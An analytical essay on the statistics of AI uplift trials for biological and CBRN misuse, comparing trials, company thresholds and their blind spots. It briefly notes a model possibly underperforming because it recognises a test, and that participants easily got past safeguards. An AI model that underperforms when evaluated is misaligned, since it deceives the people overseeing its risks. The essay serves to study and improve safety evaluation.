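Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Biologists and experienced forecasters who were surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial lost most of its ability to detect a difference. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

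Based on the nine people who finished, the difference could be anything from about 10 fewer successes per 100 people with AI to 7 more. That range excludes the 15-point increase the forecasters expected, so the trial did give them good reason to lower their estimates. It doesn't exclude a rise from 5% to 10%, which would double the number of capable people. To have an 80% chance of telling 5% from 10%, a trial needs

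2.8² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430 people per group

where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

Uplift gets harder to detect as success gets rarer. Distinguishing a success rate of one in 1,000 from three in 1,000 would take about 7,800 people per group. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, according to METR, though most of the costs would not grow with the number of AI models tested. No laboratory trial is likely to measure such a small difference directly, even though it could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

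### Why written tasks give larger effects

A computer-based study published in the same month found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer difficult biology questions and complete computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful applications. According to the abstract, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

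That number is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study was small, with 57 participants. Ten of them alternated between working with and without AI on a series of questions, while the other 47 usually did one computer task each. Still, the effect is much too large to attribute to chance, and people with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On three of the four sets that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

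Both studies used models from mid-2025, including several of the same ones, so a difference in AI probably doesn't explain the contrast. It more likely comes from what people had to do with the answers. A novice can copy a correct answer onto a written test without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to carry it out, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone do the work teaches things that text doesn't.

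The studies also scored success differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question, but a participant in the laboratory had to complete three demanding tasks to count as a success. Another possible explanation is that much of the help from AI consists of finding the right information, so it adds little where people already have it. The one set of written tasks on which AI didn't help supports this. Everyone working on it received the key scientific paper, and people scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it.

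Neither study directly estimates what a determined criminal could do. The laboratory trial made the work easier in some ways, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. But it may also have understated how much AI can help. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. In the written study, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Better use of the same models could therefore have produced more uplift in either study.

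Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because people who get a refusal know to look elsewhere. This follows from the reversed signs, since deliberate errors would increase L. But the same errors would mislead honest researchers who ask similar questions, harming them in the ordinary way that bad advice does.

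### How companies set their thresholds

AI companies publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Its upper threshold, CB-2, covers models that could help more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond past catastrophes. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm at severe scale. None of these definitions specifies how many more people would have to succeed.

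The companies therefore have to choose a measure when they run a trial. Anterola and colleagues report that written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next version, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues warn that these estimates come from small samples and lack confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model might also do worse because it recognises that it is being tested.

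If each group had ten people and scores in each typically varied by half of the group's mean, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 would be negligible. Even an exact ratio would be a poor measure of danger. Scores of 20 with AI and 10 without it give the same ratio as 90 and 45, but if a protocol needs a score of 90 to work, 20 is far too low.

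Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports two further uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. Anterola and colleagues quote its finding that no single plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. This is closer to the right measure than an average, because it considers whether any individual plan would work. But the fewer plans there are, the less reassuring the finding is. If 30 people each write a plan and none would work, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 10%.

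Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards without waiting for conclusive trial results. As a precaution, Anthropic provisionally declared that Opus 4 had crossed CB-1, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again treats all three models in that family as High for biological and chemical risk. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

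This is a sensible use of weak evidence. A medical regulator worries about approving a drug that doesn't work, so it asks for proof of an effect. A company deciding whether to keep its safeguards should worry more about missing a real effect, so it shouldn't remove them just because a result is "not significant". METR also points out in its post that safeguards take months to develop, so a company that starts only after a trial finds a problem will be late.

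### Amazon's test of average ratings

Amazon has published the most explicit set of rules, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The study's 527 participants wrote attack plans for invented scenarios. One group had an unreleased AI model from the start, another had only ordinary internet tools, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. Each plan's scores came from four to six ratings by experts who did not know which plans involved AI.

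Uplift counts as material only if the average rating rises by a statistically significant amount equal to at least 10% of the scale. The same measure must meet this standard for both new and revised plans. A separate criterion, reliability, concerns whether the model enables success "across users with a given frequency". Gupta and colleagues test it by averaging the experts' estimates of how likely the plans were to succeed, then comparing the average with a threshold based on past real-world attempts.

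Averaging has some justification as a way to measure reliability. If the experts' percentages for each plan's chance of success were accurate, their average would equal the expected share of plans that succeed. But nobody can check the percentages, because nobody will carry out the plans.

The uplift rule is less suited to its purpose. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from zero to 90% for 3% of its users and does nothing for everyone else. The average rises by 2.7 points, less than the 10 that the rule requires, so the evaluator would conclude that the model gave no material uplift. But if a million people had access to the model, 30,000 of them would now have a 90% chance of writing such a plan.

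Requiring uplift on both new and revised plans makes false alarms less likely but real danger easier to miss. In at least one domain, the effects on new and revised plans were both statistically significant and went in opposite directions. An attacker needs only one route, so a model that helps people write new plans is dangerous even if it makes existing plans worse.

Only the radiological domain met the rule for material uplift. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. It is good practice to find and fix a problem before release and then test again, but a retest with the same rules would be as likely as the first test to miss a small number of very successful users.

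### Ten people per group in the Beam trial

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the opposite problem, in which one person determines the average. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it. Before releasing it in November 2026, the company asked 20 people without a scientific education to spend five hours planning, on paper only, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. An expert scored the plans against a list of 14 requirements.

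| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

One person accounts for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would be about 1.1. If one person in ten could write a plan of that quality with either model, then about 45% of the time, one of two groups of ten would produce at least one such plan and the other would produce none. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3.

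Reflection AI acknowledges the outlier and the small sample, and usefully publishes every participant's score. But it concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, which the trial can't show. The trial had no group without a model, so nobody knows how the person who scored 56 would have done with a search engine. Also, one high score among ten people is consistent with a true rate as high as 45%.

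Reflection AI used the trial as one piece of evidence in judging "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what is already available. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for a single release, but the baseline rises with each new model. If ten successive models are each 10% more helpful than the last, each adds little, although together they multiply the available help by 2.6. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 tools avoids this problem, but it gets harder every year to arrange a control group that uses only those tools.

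Mistakes are also harder to correct after an open-weight release, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between, on the grounds that a company can tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release. It notes that this doesn't work for irreversible releases.

### Counting successes and checking the best performers

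The most direct alternative to an average is to choose a bar and count how many people reach it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, uses this idea in its definition of real uplift, which occurs when AI brings an unskilled person to the point of competently performing a complex technical task. If c is the score needed for success, the measure is

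P(Y(1) ≥ c) − P(Y(0) ≥ c)

A randomised trial can compare success rates with and without AI to estimate how much AI changes the share of people who succeed at a task. For a medical tool, such a comparison can hide people whom the tool harms, which was the objection to quantile effects. That matters much less here, because potential victims care how many people could attack them, not whether the same people could have done so without AI.

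Counting only the people who reach the bar requires a large sample, as the figure of 430 people per group shows. If nobody in either group reaches it, the result also doesn't show how close they came. Researchers can therefore count people who pass intermediate steps as well, as Hong and colleagues did, provided that they choose the steps beforehand and focus mainly on the hard ones. Progress through easy steps can look impressive but add little to overall success.

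Another proposal is to look at the best performers, since an attacker is unlikely to be an average participant. Zhang and colleagues show the mean scores of the top half of each group alongside the overall means. One objection is that extremes in small samples are mostly noise. Even if AI has no effect, the top scorer will be in the AI group in half of trials with equal group sizes. The top score also tends to be higher in a larger group. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of ten people will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 40 about 2.2.

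The reply is right about comparisons between groups, but it doesn't justify ignoring an excellent plan, because one workable plan shows that someone with that access could produce it. Researchers should next find out whether the plan came from luck, existing knowledge or the AI. Other experts could score it again without knowing where it came from, and researchers could read the person's conversation with the model to see who contributed which ideas. They should then repeat the trial with new people, just as a redesigned tool needs fresh test cases.

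### Skilled users and experts

Researchers can study the most skilled people much more efficiently if they select them before the trial. Suppose that only the most skilled tenth of people have any chance of success, and that AI raises their success rate from 20% to 40%. Across everyone, the rate rises from 2% to 4%, and detecting that takes about 1,140 people per group. If researchers first give a short skills test and randomise only the top tenth, they need about 80 people per group. They would have to test about 1,600 people to find those 160, but a short test is much cheaper than weeks in a laboratory, and Amazon's study attracted more than 2,000 registrations.

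The 2026 trial guidelines recommend measuring participants' skill before the trial. Researchers can then report results at each skill level without the bias that comes from sorting people by how they used the AI. In the Beam trial, such a test might have shown whether the person who scored 56 already knew more than the others.

Anterola and colleagues want more studies of experts, who are central to the companies' upper thresholds. The formula for successive stages shows why. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of success at each of a project's four stages, while an expert has a 90% chance at the first three and a 10% chance at the fourth. AI raises the chance at the fourth stage to 30% for both.

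| Person | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Added successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3 | 2 |
| Expert | 7.3% | 21.9% | 3 | 1,458 |

The ratio is the same for both, so a threshold such as "twice as good" would treat the two results alike, even though the expert's absolute gain is larger and far easier to detect. SecureBio tests AI models for biological risks, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks from OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 model. The testers found that the model still needed human input because its judgement was limited. An expert can supply that judgement, but the Active Site novices often could not.

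Expert trials are harder to run than novice trials. According to METR's post, experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. Experts also differ much more than novices do. Having each expert do matched tasks with and without AI would remove much of that variation from the comparison.

There is still a case for studying novices, because there are so many more of them. Given the figures in the table, novices would account for most of the added successes if they made more than about 730 attempts for every attempt by an expert. Uplift trials can't measure how many novices or experts would try, because that depends on their motives and opportunities.
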